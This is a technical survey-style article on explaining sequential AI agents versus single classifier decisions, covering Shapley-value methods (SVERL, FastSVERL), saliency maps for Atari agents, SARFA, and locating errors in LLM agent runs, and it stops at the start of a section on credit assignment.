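# Explaining a sequential agent compared with explaining a single classifier decision

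## What is explained when a classifier decides, and what when an agent acts?

Explainable artificial intelligence is the study of methods that help people understand why an AI system gave a particular output or took a particular action. Its best-known methods suit classifiers, which take one input and return one answer, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. An agent, by contrast, acts many times in a row, each action changes the situation it faces next, and whether it did well may become clear only at the end. Game-playing programs and robots are agents in this sense, as are the language models that now repair software and answer airline customers. Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) is the branch of the field that builds explanations for agents that learn from rewards.

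### How the field came to start with classifiers

People wanted explanations from AI systems well before neural networks became common. According to *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, a 2026 overview by Baier, Keane and colleagues, the builders of expert systems (rule-based programs that gave medical and other specialist advice) considered explanation essential to successful deployment. In 2004 van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*, applied the idea from medical expert systems to an army training simulation whose users struggled to understand what the simulated forces were doing. Their system was one of the early ones to be called "explainable AI", and it explained the behavior of agents.

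The modern field owes much of its identity to a programme run from 2017 to 2021 by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds US military research. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha) describes the aim as creating systems whose decisions end users can understand and appropriately trust. Gunning's slides for the programme, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017), list questions a user might ask a system, including "Why did you do that?" and "How do I correct an error?" Both questions suit an agent at least as well as a classifier. But many of the early advances concerned systems that make a single decision, especially neural-network classifiers, and Baier and colleagues think the field overlooked the more interesting problem as a result. DARPA's programme later widened from classifiers to other tasks, and *A Survey of Explainable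 Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) credits the programme with starting the interest in explainable reinforcement learning (XRL).

### A classifier and its feature scores

A classifier is a function, $y = f(x)$, whose input $x$ is made up of features, such as the pixels of a picture or the words of a text. A feature attribution scores each feature by how much it contributed to the output $y$. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to sort job advertisements into information technology and everything else, then scored the words. "Software" pushed the answer towards information technology, "accounting" pushed it away, and the ambiguous "development" scored close to zero. They also disturbed the data slightly to see whether the features kept their ranking. The rank correlation, where 1 would mean an identical order, was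 0.86 for a simple linear model and 0.61 for a small neural network.

Many attributions rest on the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort fairly. Take a set $F$ of players and a function $v$ that gives the payoff any subset $C$ of them would earn together. The Shapley value of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr).$$

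The difference on the right is what player $i$ adds by joining the coalition $C$. The fraction is the share of all joining orders in which exactly the members of $C$ arrive before $i$. If the players join one at a time, the formula gives what player $i$ adds on arrival, averaged over every possible order.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) uses the example of a parliament with 100 seats. Parties A and B hold 49 seats each, and party C holds 2. A vote needs a simple majority, so any two parties can pass it together but none can pass it alone. The payoff is 1 if the vote passes and 0 if it fails. The three parties can join a coalition in six different orders, and in every order the second party to join gives the coalition its majority. Each party is second in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value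 of one third. Party C therefore has as much power as A or B, despite holding only 2 seats.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets all four of the following conditions. The players' values add up to the whole payoff (efficiency). Two players who would add the same amount to every coalition get the same value (symmetry), and a player who never adds anything gets zero (nullity). If one game's payoff is a weighted sum of the payoffs of two others, each player's value in that game is the same weighted sum of their values in the other two (linearity).

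For a classifier, the feature values become the players and the prediction becomes the payoff. The scores then add up to the difference between the prediction for this input and the prediction with no feature known. Because $f$ is defined only for complete inputs, whoever computes the scores must decide what it would predict with some features missing. Beechey and colleagues describe two common solutions. Both average over the values that the missing features might take, but only one takes the known features into account. When features are correlated, as words in a text are, the two solutions can give different scores for the same prediction.

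### An agent and its return

Reinforcement learning needs a larger vocabulary. At step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$, and the agent picks an action $a_t$. Its rule for picking is the policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The environment then moves to a new state with probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$, a step known as the transition, and returns a number, the reward. The sequence of states, actions and observations in one run is a trajectory. The agent's task is to make the return as large as possible, that is, the sum of rewards from step $t$ onward:

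$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and usually makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the tenth reward from now counts for about 39% of its undiscounted value.

The policy and the environment both involve chance, so the return can't be known in advance. The value function $v^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent follows policy $\pi$, and $q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if it takes action $a$ first and then follows $\pi$. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) defines the advantage as $q^\pi(s,a) - v^\pi(s)$, which is how much better it is, on average, to take action $a$ first than to follow the policy from the start.

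A language model that uses tools fits this scheme. *From Novice to Expert* (2024) defines the state as the instructions plus every observation and action so far, which in practice is the text in the model's context. An action is a message or a tool call. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes messages from tool calls because a message does not directly alter the outside world, while a tool call can fetch new information or change something.

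The context is only part of the world's state, though. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline in which the agent can't see the database directly and learns about it only by calling tools. Strictly, such an agent acts on the history of what it has seen, so *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) writes the policy as $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$, where $h_t$ is the history. The tools in τ-bench are deterministic, but the customer is a second language model whose replies vary from run to run. At the end, the agent gets a reward of 1 if the database matches the correct result and its messages contained the necessary facts, and 0 otherwise. Giving a single reward at the end is common, and *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) does the same.

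An agent's run of only one step amounts to a classifier decision, with the state as input, the action as output, and no later steps. Zhang and colleagues describe training a language model on single responses this way, as a decision process with horizon $T = 1$. Milani and colleagues observe that any single step of a longer run also looks like a classification, with the state as input and the action as label, so methods for explaining classifiers apply to it.

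### The cancelled ticket

In an invented example, an airline-service agent is helping a customer who can no longer travel and wants to cancel, but only if the money is refunded. At step 2 the agent calls a tool and reads the fare rule, under which the ticket is non-refundable. But at step 3 it writes in its notes that the ticket is refundable. Over the next few steps it looks up the booking and the payment card, promises the customer a refund and asks for confirmation, which the customer gives. At step 9 it cancels the ticket, and the customer loses both the seat and the fare.

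Similar errors occur in benchmark runs. *MemComposer* (2026) prints the log of an airline agent that told a customer a change of plan qualified for a full refund, asked for confirmation and cancelled the reservation. The tool carried out the call, and the payment history shows a charge of $104 and a refund of $104. Although the agent had promised the refund two turns before the cancellation, a review of the run identified the cancellation as the root cause because the agent had not verified that the customer's reason was eligible.

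A perfect attribution can be applied to step 9 of the invented run, with three pieces of the context as the players: the note, the customer's confirmation and the fare rule. In this example, the agent cancels if and only if it has both the note and the confirmation. The payoff is 1 if it cancels. The note and the confirmation play the same part, so they get the same score. The fare rule never makes a difference and gets zero. Since the scores must add up to 1, the note and the confirmation get one half each.

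These scores correctly identify what produced the behaviour at step 9, a property researchers call faithfulness. But a run in which the ticket really was refundable and the cancellation was good service would produce the same scores, so they cannot explain why this run failed. The zero for the fare rule is a clue only to someone who has already read the rule and compared it with the note. An attribution for step 3 would be closer to the source of the failure, but a person would need to know to look at step 3 before asking for one.

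### From one decision to a whole run

An explanation of a classifier's decision covers one pair, an input $x$ and an output $y$. Chaduvula and colleagues argue that an explanation of an agent must cover the trajectory, because success and failure belong to the run as a whole. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point about SHAP and LIME, two popular attribution methods. Chaduvula and colleagues tested the idea on 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, with OpenAI's o4-mini as the agent. A second model, GPT-5, read each log and flagged faults such as losing track of the task's state. It flagged that fault in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. (The percentages fit 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes, although the paper elsewhere counts 22 failures and 28 successes.) They then trained a small classifier to predict success from the flags and computed Shapley scores for its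 predictions. Losing track of the task's state ranked second among the six kinds of fault, just behind straying from the user's intent.

Such a ranking describes failures in general and cannot show where a particular run went wrong. Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that attribution is unreliable for diagnosing an agent's runs. Their experiment supports this only for attribution applied to the flags, since they never scored the agent's own inputs at a given step. A language model produced the flags by reading the logs, and they show only what tends to accompany failure.

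A run may also have no single faulty step. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, had people mark the first mistake in 2,518 runs from software engineering, computer use and science. In about 43% of the failed runs, the failure built up gradually, with no turning point.

When a failure can be traced to a single error, that error tends to occur long before the failure is visible. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to trace the origin of the error in 95 failed runs. In the 88 runs where steps could be counted, the error typically entered 18% of the way through. The visible failure came a median of 5.5 steps later, and at most 126. In 32 of the 95 runs, the log already contained evidence against the error when the agent made it. Wang and colleagues report no systematic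 human check of these annotations, but they did examine by hand the 11 runs in which the model placed the origin later than existing human labels did. The model and those labels agreed to within one step in 59% of the 88 runs. Rahman and colleagues, who used human labels throughout, found that the last step looked correct on its own in 84.1% of failed software and computer-use runs, so explaining only that step would miss the error. This delay is the reason for research on credit assignment, which tries to work out how much each earlier action contributed to a later result.

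A classifier's mistake on one photograph doesn't affect its decision on the next, but an agent's mistake can affect later steps because the agent writes part of its own future input. The note from step 3 stays in the context at every later step, and the customer confirms only because the agent, relying on the note, has promised a refund. Both halves of the attribution for step 9 therefore lead back to step 3, but the scores don't show this. Rahman and colleagues found that in software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Part of the increase arises because hard tasks would cluster mistakes even if no mistake caused another. Earlier mistakes probably cause some of it too, since model judges that read the same runs classed 58% of the mistakes in the first third as new rather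 than carried over from earlier ones, compared with only 39% in the last third.

The environment also affects the result. If the cancellation tool had refused non-refundable fares, the wrong note would have done little harm. In τ-bench, the tools reject some forbidden actions, such as using a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, but leave the agent to follow other rules itself. Feedback matters just as much. The software agents that Rahman and colleagues studied overlooked their own mistakes in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of tasks, because failing tests exposed the errors. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved 19% of tasks. An explanation that covers only the agent's policy would miss much of the reason for this difference.

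A trained classifier normally gives the same label to the same picture twice, whereas a language model agent samples its actions and may act differently on a second attempt. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports an agent that solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten tries and about 36% on all ten. The strongest recent models vary too. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a programming benchmark with five runs per task, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks and in all five runs on 9; for GPT-6 Astra the counts were 36 and 15. "Why did the agent cancel the ticket?" can therefore mean why it did so in this run or why it tends to do so, and an answer to one may be wrong for the other. Runs with the same outcome can also have different explanations, so *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures whether an agent takes similar paths separately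 from whether it gets the same outcome.

An action's purpose may also lie several steps ahead. The airline agent's lookup of the payment card makes sense only as preparation for a refund. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, where explaining why it chose a route is more informative than explaining why it braked at one intersection. Baier and colleagues' main objection to using feature attribution alone on an agent's policy is that the scores may identify the features behind an action but don't show how the action serves the long-term objective or how the agent expects to deal with the consequences.

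### What there is to explain in an agent

Baier and colleagues distinguish three objects of explanation: the decision sequence and whatever influenced it, the algorithm that makes the decisions, and the environment. The cancelled ticket raises questions about all three. Questions about the sequence include why the agent wrote "refundable" after reading the opposite, and why nothing changed its course before step 9. An engineer might ask how the model turns a context into an action and what in its training left it prone to such a slip, which are questions about the algorithm. The airline might ask what the cancellation tool checks before it acts and whether the agent's model of those checks was correct, which are questions about the environment and any gap between it and the agent's model of it.

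Research on planning, where a program works out a sequence of actions from a model of the task, already answers part of the first question. Planning researchers have long used causal links, which record how one action supplies a condition that a later action needs. With such a record, step 9 would point to the belief about refunds that step 3 introduced. Baier and colleagues complain that researchers in planning, reinforcement learning and robotics seldom borrow such methods from one another, though in principle nearly all of them would transfer.

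Researchers have not agreed on how to categorize XRL methods. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed more than 250 papers from a search that ran through 2024 and sorted them by whether they explain a whole policy, a particular sequence of interactions or a single action. Cheng and colleagues sort methods by whether they identify important features of an observation, critical steps in a trajectory or influential training data, with a further class for policies that people can read directly. In 2022, Milani and colleagues divided explanations into those that use features to explain single actions, those that use the training process and those that explain long-term behaviour. About half of the papers they listed fell into the first group, which is closest to classifier methods, and only nine dealt with long-term behaviour.

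## Can feature scores and saliency maps explain an agent?

The XRL methods closest to classifier explanation score the features an agent observes at a single step. A classifier's feature scores can only explain its prediction, but an agent's could explain the action it takes, the return it can expect or the estimate many agents make of that return. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) argued in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* that earlier users of Shapley values in reinforcement learning had overlooked this difference and so gave incorrect or incomplete explanations. In the 2025 version of their framework, Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning (SVERL), Beechey and colleagues call the three targets behaviour, outcome and prediction.

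### One payoff for each target

The characteristic function gives the payoff for each set $C$ of known features, and SVERL has one such function for each target. For behaviour, the payoff is the probability that the agent picks action $a$ in state $s$ when it knows only the features in $C$:

$$\tilde{\pi}_s^a(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\pi(a \mid s').$$

Here $s_C$ stands for the values of the known features. The weight $p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)$ is the fraction of the agent's time in states with those values that it spends in state $s'$. An agent with hidden features therefore acts as it would on average across the states it can't tell apart. Beechey and colleagues proved that no other policy restricted to the known features comes closer to the original in mean squared error. They also considered training a new agent on the known features alone, but such an agent solves a different problem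 and may never converge on a policy. Another option they considered was replacing the hidden features with a placeholder value, which the original agent has never learned to treat as "unknown".

For outcomes, the payoff is the expected return from $s$:

$$\tilde{v}_s^\pi(C) = \mathbb{E}_\mu[G_t \mid S_t = s].$$

The policy $\mu$ uses the partly informed probabilities $\tilde{\pi}_s^a(C)$ whenever the agent is in state $s$, and the original policy with full information in every other state, so any change in the return must come from the information available to the agent in $s$.

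For predictions, the payoff is the average of the estimates $\hat{v}^\pi$ that the agent, or someone watching it, would make for the states that match the known features:

$$\hat{v}_s^\pi(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\hat{v}^\pi(s').$$

In this case the agent still sees everything, and only the forecaster loses information.

### The road sign

Beechey and colleagues illustrate the targets with a self-driving car that navigates by road signs. At the first junction, the sign shows a right arrow and a distance of 10 miles. The car turns right and comes to a second junction, where the sign shows a left arrow and a distance of 2 miles. It turns left and reaches its destination. If it had turned left at the first junction, it would have arrived by another route of the same length.

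The explanation for the car's right turn depends on what the car would have done after seeing only part of the sign. Agent A follows the arrow if it's visible and otherwise picks a side at random. Agent B turns right if it sees either the arrow or the distance (10 miles), and otherwise picks at random. For agent A, seeing the arrow raises the probability of a right turn from 0.5 to 1, whether or not the agent has already seen the distance, so the arrow scores 0.5 and the distance 0. For agent B, whichever feature comes first raises the probability from 0.5 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each feature comes first in one of the two possible orders, so each scores an average of 0.25.

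When the whole sign is visible, both agents always turn right. Their scores differ only because they would react differently to partial signs, which they never see on the road.

SVERL's own rule for hidden features produces agent B's scores. The car passes the two junctions equally often, and either the arrow or the distance is enough to tell them apart, so each gets 0.25. The distance gets this score even if the car's software never reads it. The other common rule draws the hidden values independently of the known ones, and gives zero to any feature that the policy doesn't use. But it also creates signs that never occur, such as a right arrow with 2 miles, and a neural network's response to an impossible input may mean little. Beechey and colleagues prefer SVERL's rule, partly because most networks make some use of every input. Under that rule, however, a high score may show only that a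 feature is informative about the action.

For the outcome scores, the car loses 1 point per action and gains 10 for arriving, with no discounting. From the first junction, the car earns 8 points whichever way it turns, because the sign affects the turn but not the distance travelled, so both features score 0. At the second junction, the correct turn earns 9 points, while the wrong one takes the car off the map and ends the run with −1. Guessing would earn 4 on average. Direction therefore scores 5 and distance 0 for agent A, and each scores 2.5 for agent B.

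For the right turn at the first junction, SVERL's own rule gives these figures:

| Payoff | Nothing known | Direction only | Distance only | Both known | Direction's score | Distance's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: probability of turning right | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Outcome: expected return | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction: estimated return | 8.5 | 8 | 8 | 8 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

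The prediction scores are negative because an observer who knows nothing would guess 8.5, halfway between the two junctions, and the sign shows that the car is at the junction further from its destination. The same sign therefore has a positive, zero or negative score depending on the target.

### A forecast is not performance

Before SVERL, several researchers had applied the SHAP package to an agent's value function. The resulting scores don't necessarily show which features help the agent to do well, as Beechey and colleagues showed with two counterexamples in 2023. In the first, an agent moves around a small grid where the best move is always north. The expected return is 8 from the lower row and 9 from the upper row, so the average forecast is 8.5. Learning that the agent is in the lower row reduces the forecast to 8, so the row coordinate gets a score of −0.5. Yet the coordinate contributes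 nothing to the agent's performance, because the agent would go north and earn 8 even without knowing its row.

In the second counterexample, an agent plays noughts and crosses perfectly against a perfect opponent, so every game ends in a draw and the value function is zero everywhere. All nine squares therefore score zero, even in a position where the opponent has two in a row and the agent will lose unless it blocks. In the same position, the outcome scores are highest for the opponent's two squares.

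Both errors occur because a value function predicts the return of an agent that sees every feature. Hiding a feature from the value function doesn't change what the agent sees, so the calculation leaves out how the agent would act without that feature.

Behaviour scores can also mislead people about performance. In a third grid, the horizontal coordinate contributed more than the vertical one to the probability of the best action, but the two contributed equally to the expected return because the horizontal coordinate also made the worst action more likely. In a simulated taxi that had not yet collected its passenger, information about the destination even reduced the expected return, because an agent given the destination but not the passenger's location became more likely to drive to the destination first.

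In the code-breaking game Mastermind, the same clue can get different scores depending on whether the target of the explanation is behaviour, outcome or prediction. In a version that Beechey and colleagues analysed in 2025, the code has two letters, each A or B, and the agent first guesses AA. The reply is that one letter is in the right place, which leaves AB and BA as possible codes. This clue gets a high positive score for behaviour and for outcome because it helps the agent choose its next guess. Its prediction score is strongly negative because a reply of zero would have left only BB.

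Scores for single states are hard to combine into a description of the whole agent. Beechey and colleagues proved that averaging behaviour or prediction scores over the states an agent visits, weighted by how often it visits them, gives every feature exactly zero. The scores measure differences from the agent's own average, and these cancel out, as with the prediction scores of −0.25 at the first junction and 0.25 at the second. Outcome scores don't have to cancel. The 2023 paper also includes a version that hides a feature in every state of the run, which gave 1.43 for the horizontal coordinate and 0.64 for the vertical one in one small grid.

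The scores are also easy to over-interpret. In the 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues explained why one of the taxi's coordinates mattered more than the other. Two years later they reported that they had accidentally swapped the two scores, and that they had based their explanation on only some of the feature combinations that determine them. They warn that Shapley values don't reveal causal mechanisms or an agent's internal reasoning, and that people should treat any explanation based on the scores as a hypothesis to test.

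### The cost, and a learned approximation

With $n$ features there are $2^n$ sets of known features, and each payoff is an average over the states. The number of terms in an exact explanation is therefore on the order of $2^n$ times the number of states. The largest example in the 2025 framework paper, a game of Minesweeper on a four-by-four board, has 16 features and about 175,000 states, so one explanation takes up to about 11.5 billion terms. Explaining outcomes is harder still, because each combination of a state and a set of known features defines a slightly different policy, and the return of each policy has to be estimated.

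Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, replace the exact calculation with neural networks, in a method called FastSVERL. The first network receives a state with some features masked and tries to predict the probability that the agent, seeing everything, would give to an action. It learns by minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\pi(a \mid s) - \hat{\pi}(s, a \mid C)\bigr|^2.$$

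Because many states look the same once features are masked, the network can't match each of them. The squared error is smallest when it outputs their average, which is precisely the behaviour payoff $\tilde{\pi}_s^a(C)$. A second network outputs a score $\hat{\phi}^i$ for every feature at once. It learns to make the scores of any set of features add up to what that set contributes, by minimizing

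$$\mathbb{E}\,\Bigl|\tilde{\pi}_s^a(C) - \tilde{\pi}_s^a(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in C} \hat{\phi}^i(s, a)\Bigr|^2.$$

During training, the sets $C$ appear with frequencies derived from the weights in the Shapley formula. A final correction divides any remainder equally among the features so that the scores add up to the right total. Outcome explanations need one more network, which estimates the return when the agent lacks some features in a given state. Beechey and Şimşek proved that networks with sufficient capacity would recover the exact scores if training reached the best possible solution.

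The networks' accuracy could be checked only where exact scores were available. The main test was a Mastermind game with 8 features and 53 states, in which every network's mean squared error fell below 0.01. That means a typical error below 0.1, which is small but not negligible next to a score such as 0.25. Errors also accumulated, so networks that relied on another network's output were less accurate than those given exact payoffs. A variant that replaces the first network with one randomly drawn matching state avoided this problem and took about half as much training.

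In larger Mastermind games, with 24, 30 and 36 features and at least 280 billion states in the largest, Beechey and Şimşek could test only whether training converged. It converged in all three, after 1.1 to 1.3 million updates for the first network and 0.7 to 0.8 million for the second, and larger games did not clearly need more updates. This is good evidence that the method is computationally feasible at that size, but weaker evidence that the scores are right, because the second network learns to explain the first network's approximation and nobody can compute the true values for comparison. In one position from the largest game, the scores looked sensible. The recent guesses that narrowed down the code scored highest, and the empty rows scored close to zero.

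Another test used agents that were still learning. When an agent's policy improved suddenly, the explanations lagged behind it and their error rose sharply. The error stayed fairly low when the explanation networks were updated ten or more times for every update to the agent.

### Saliency maps for agents that see images

An agent that plays a video game from the screen has thousands of pixels as features, many more than FastSVERL's tests covered. For such agents researchers have mostly used saliency maps, which mark the parts of the image to which the output is most sensitive. Early maps for agents used gradients, the rate at which the output changes as each pixel changes. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found these maps hard to read and instead blurred small parts of the screen. At each location $(i,j)$, they mixed the current frame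 $I_t$ with a blurred copy $A(I_t)$:

$$\Phi(I_t, i, j) = I_t \odot (1 - M_{ij}) + A(I_t) \odot M_{ij}.$$

The mask $M_{ij}$ is close to 1 at the chosen location and fades to 0 around it, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. If the location contains the ball, the blur makes the agent less certain where the ball is. The saliency of the location is half the squared change in the policy network's outputs just before they become probabilities:

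$$S_\pi(t, i, j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl\|\pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t})\bigr\|^2.$$

Here $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames so far, and $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with only the latest frame blurred. Greydanus and colleagues made a second map in the same way for the agent's estimate of its return. In SVERL's terms, the first map concerns behaviour and the second concerns prediction.

They used these maps to describe the strategies of three strong agents. Their Pong agent won more than 95% of its games, often with a shot that the built-in opponent couldn't return. While it lined up this shot, the map highlighted its own paddle and little else, not even the ball. They concluded that it had learned a fixed series of moves that worked because the ball and the opponent behaved predictably. In Space Invaders, the maps highlighted an alien before the agent shot at it, so they concluded that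 it was aiming at individual targets. In Breakout, the agent's estimate of its return suddenly became sensitive to one end of the brick wall. They took this as the start of a plan to dig a tunnel there.

Greydanus and colleagues tested their saliency maps in an experiment with a known answer. They added pixels to the top of the screen that encoded the move an expert agent would make, and trained some agents with these hints and others with random values in their place. They couldn't tell the two groups apart from behaviour alone, but the maps clearly showed that the first group relied on the hint pixels. The maps also helped with debugging. They showed that a weak Ms. Pac-Man agent was insensitive to the ghosts, which led the researchers to notice that the rewards included no penalty for being caught by one.

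The method has two weaknesses. It blurs only the latest frame, so it can't score what the agent remembers from earlier ones. Greydanus and colleagues shrank the agent's memory signal by 1% and found the policy most sensitive to this just before the ball reached the paddle, but they called the result preliminary. The method also blurs only one region at a time. Agent B in the road-sign example would still turn right with certainty if it lost only the arrow or only the distance, so a one-at-a-time test would score both at zero. Shapley values avoid this because they also measure what each feature adds when the other is missing.

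### Which action does the map explain?

A region of the input can affect the network's outputs but have little to do with the action the agent chose. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a chess position in which the program Stockfish traps a rook and a queen with a bishop move. White's own queen plays no part in the tactic, but removing it makes every white move worse, so earlier methods highlighted it. The paper's alternative, SARFA, needs the value $Q(s,a)$ that the agent gives to each action and combines two measurements.

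The first is specificity. SARFA turns the values into shares that add up to 1, with $P(s,\hat{a}) = e^{Q(s,\hat{a})} / \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$ for the chosen action $\hat{a}$. It then records how far this share drops, $\Delta p$, when a feature is removed. The second measurement, relevance, compares the remaining actions with one another before and after the removal. If their relative values shift a lot, as measured by the divergence $D_{KL}$, the feature probably matters for some other action. The final score is

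$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}, \qquad K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}.$$

In an invented example, the chosen move has value 2 and two other moves have value 1 each. If removing the queen lowers all three by 1, the shares stay the same and the queen scores 0. If removing a knight lowers only the chosen move, from 2 to 0, the knight scores 0.59. If removing a pawn leaves the chosen move at 2 but raises one of the others from 1 to 3, the pawn scores 0.46, compared with 0.50 without the relevance term. Puri and colleagues want such a pawn to score low, since it affects a different move. The formula therefore gives a score of 0 to features that affect every action equally, but in a case like this it only slightly reduces the score of a feature that affects a rival action.

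To test SARFA, Puri and colleagues asked three strong players to mark the important pieces in 100 chess puzzles, each with one correct move. SARFA's maps agreed with the majority of the players better than two earlier methods did, and using both measurements worked better than using either alone. The test shows that the maps match what experts think is important in a position, but it can't show that they match what Stockfish relied on, since a program may find the same move in a different way.

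### Testing the claims by changing the game

People tend to infer more from a saliency map than which pixels the agent is sensitive to. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined 90 papers and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims about agents based on saliency maps. All 46 claims assumed that the agent was focusing on the highlighted area, and 40 also explained the agent's behaviour. Only 3 had further experimental evidence. Greydanus and colleagues' interpretations of saliency maps for Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout were among the 43 without it. Some claims were too vague to test, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

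Atrey and colleagues proposed that every claim based on a saliency map should name the highlighted objects, what the agent has supposedly learned about them and the behaviour that results. They made maps with three methods, one using gradients, one blurring parts of the screen and one masking whole objects. They then tested three claims by changing the state of the game in ToyBox, a set of rewritten Atari games. Blurring produces a screen that the game would never show, whereas ToyBox let them move an object and have the game itself draw the new screen.

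In Breakout, the claim was that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels in the brick wall. If so, moving the bricks sideways should have moved the highlighted area with the tunnel. Instead, the tunnel became less salient when the bricks were moved left and more salient when they were moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, the ball and paddle were also moved to the far left, but the original pattern did not return. The saliency depended heavily on where the tunnel was, which counts against a general skill of aiming at tunnels, although the agent might still have learned to aim at tunnels in one place.

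In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the score shown on the screen was often as salient as the player's own character. The claim was that the agent used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues altered the score in four ways, by resetting it to zero from time to time, changing it at random, keeping it fixed, or making it count down from 3,000. All four changed how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. Across the four alterations and three kinds of saliency map, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from −0.10 to 0.29. The maps correctly showed that the agent was sensitive to the score, but they gave almost no indication of which alterations would reduce its performance or by how much.

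Atrey and colleagues found only weak evidence that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach the player. They tested this because the pattern seemed to appear in the saliency maps and suggested that the agent had learned to notice nearby enemies and avoid them. Across 1,000 frames, the object-masking maps showed no consistent relation between an enemy's distance and its saliency, while the blur maps showed a modest correlation for all five enemies (between −0.19 and −0.32). When the researchers moved the enemies themselves, the effect in the blur maps was statistically significant for only one of the five, and it was weak (−0.13).

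These tests show that a plausible claim based on a saliency map can fail when tested. They covered two games and one type of agent, so they can't show how often such claims are wrong. Atrey and colleagues concluded that the maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but can't confirm them.

Later work has done more to improve the maps than to settle this problem. In *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024) argue that perturbing one region at a time misses the joint effect of several regions. Their method, VisionMask, trains a separate network to draw a map for each possible action. The agent should still choose that action when it sees only the highlighted pixels, and should have no preference when it sees only the rest. In six environments, including driving and 3D games, they report that VisionMask's maps are more faithful than those of Greydanus and colleagues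 and of SARFA. A map is faithful in this sense if the highlighted pixels are enough to produce the action and removing them prevents it, but such a map can still lead a viewer to a false story about tunnels.

There is also still no trained agent whose workings are known well enough to check a map against them. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, point out that the hint-pixel experiment worked as a check only because the researchers had put the answer there themselves. Maier and colleagues rebuilt the Atari console in software so that every part is known and gradients can pass through it. Its memory and screen output exactly matched those of a reference version on all 64 games they tried. Attribution methods can therefore be tested on the console itself, for instance by tracing how the joystick affects the screen, but the neural network that plays the games remains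 as opaque as before.

### What an exact score leaves out

An exact attribution for a single action measures how much each observed feature changed the probability of that action, given a stated rule for handling hidden features. This can reveal a dependence that nobody would notice from behaviour, as it did with the hint pixels. It can also refute a claim that the agent ignores some part of its input, provided the rule doesn't credit inputs that are merely correlated with the ones the agent uses.

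Outcome scores cover more of the future than behaviour scores because they are computed from the whole later return, but they can still omit important facts. The sign at the first junction has an outcome score of zero, and so do the coordinates in the grid where the agent always goes north. The coordinates score zero because the agent does the same thing whatever information it has, while the sign scores zero because either turn leads to the destination equally fast. Behaviour scores distinguish the two cases, since they are zero in the grid and 0.25 at the junction. But neither kind of score shows that the two roads are the same length, which is what a passenger would want to hear. Someone has to learn where each action leads from the environment or from a model of it.

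Even outcome scores leave out earlier steps, as the attribution for the cancelled ticket did. At the second junction, for example, they assign none of the expected return to the right turn that brought the car there.

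## Which earlier step gets the credit or blame for a delayed result?

An agent that receives a single reward at the end of a run can learn from it only if its training method identifies which actions led to it. In 1961, Marvin Minsky described this as the problem of distributing credit for success among many decisions. When the decisions follow one another in time, researchers call it temporal credit assignment. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines it as estimating from experience how much an action influences an outcome. The survey found that researchers broadly agree on this idea but measure the influence in many different ways.

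### The advantage of an action

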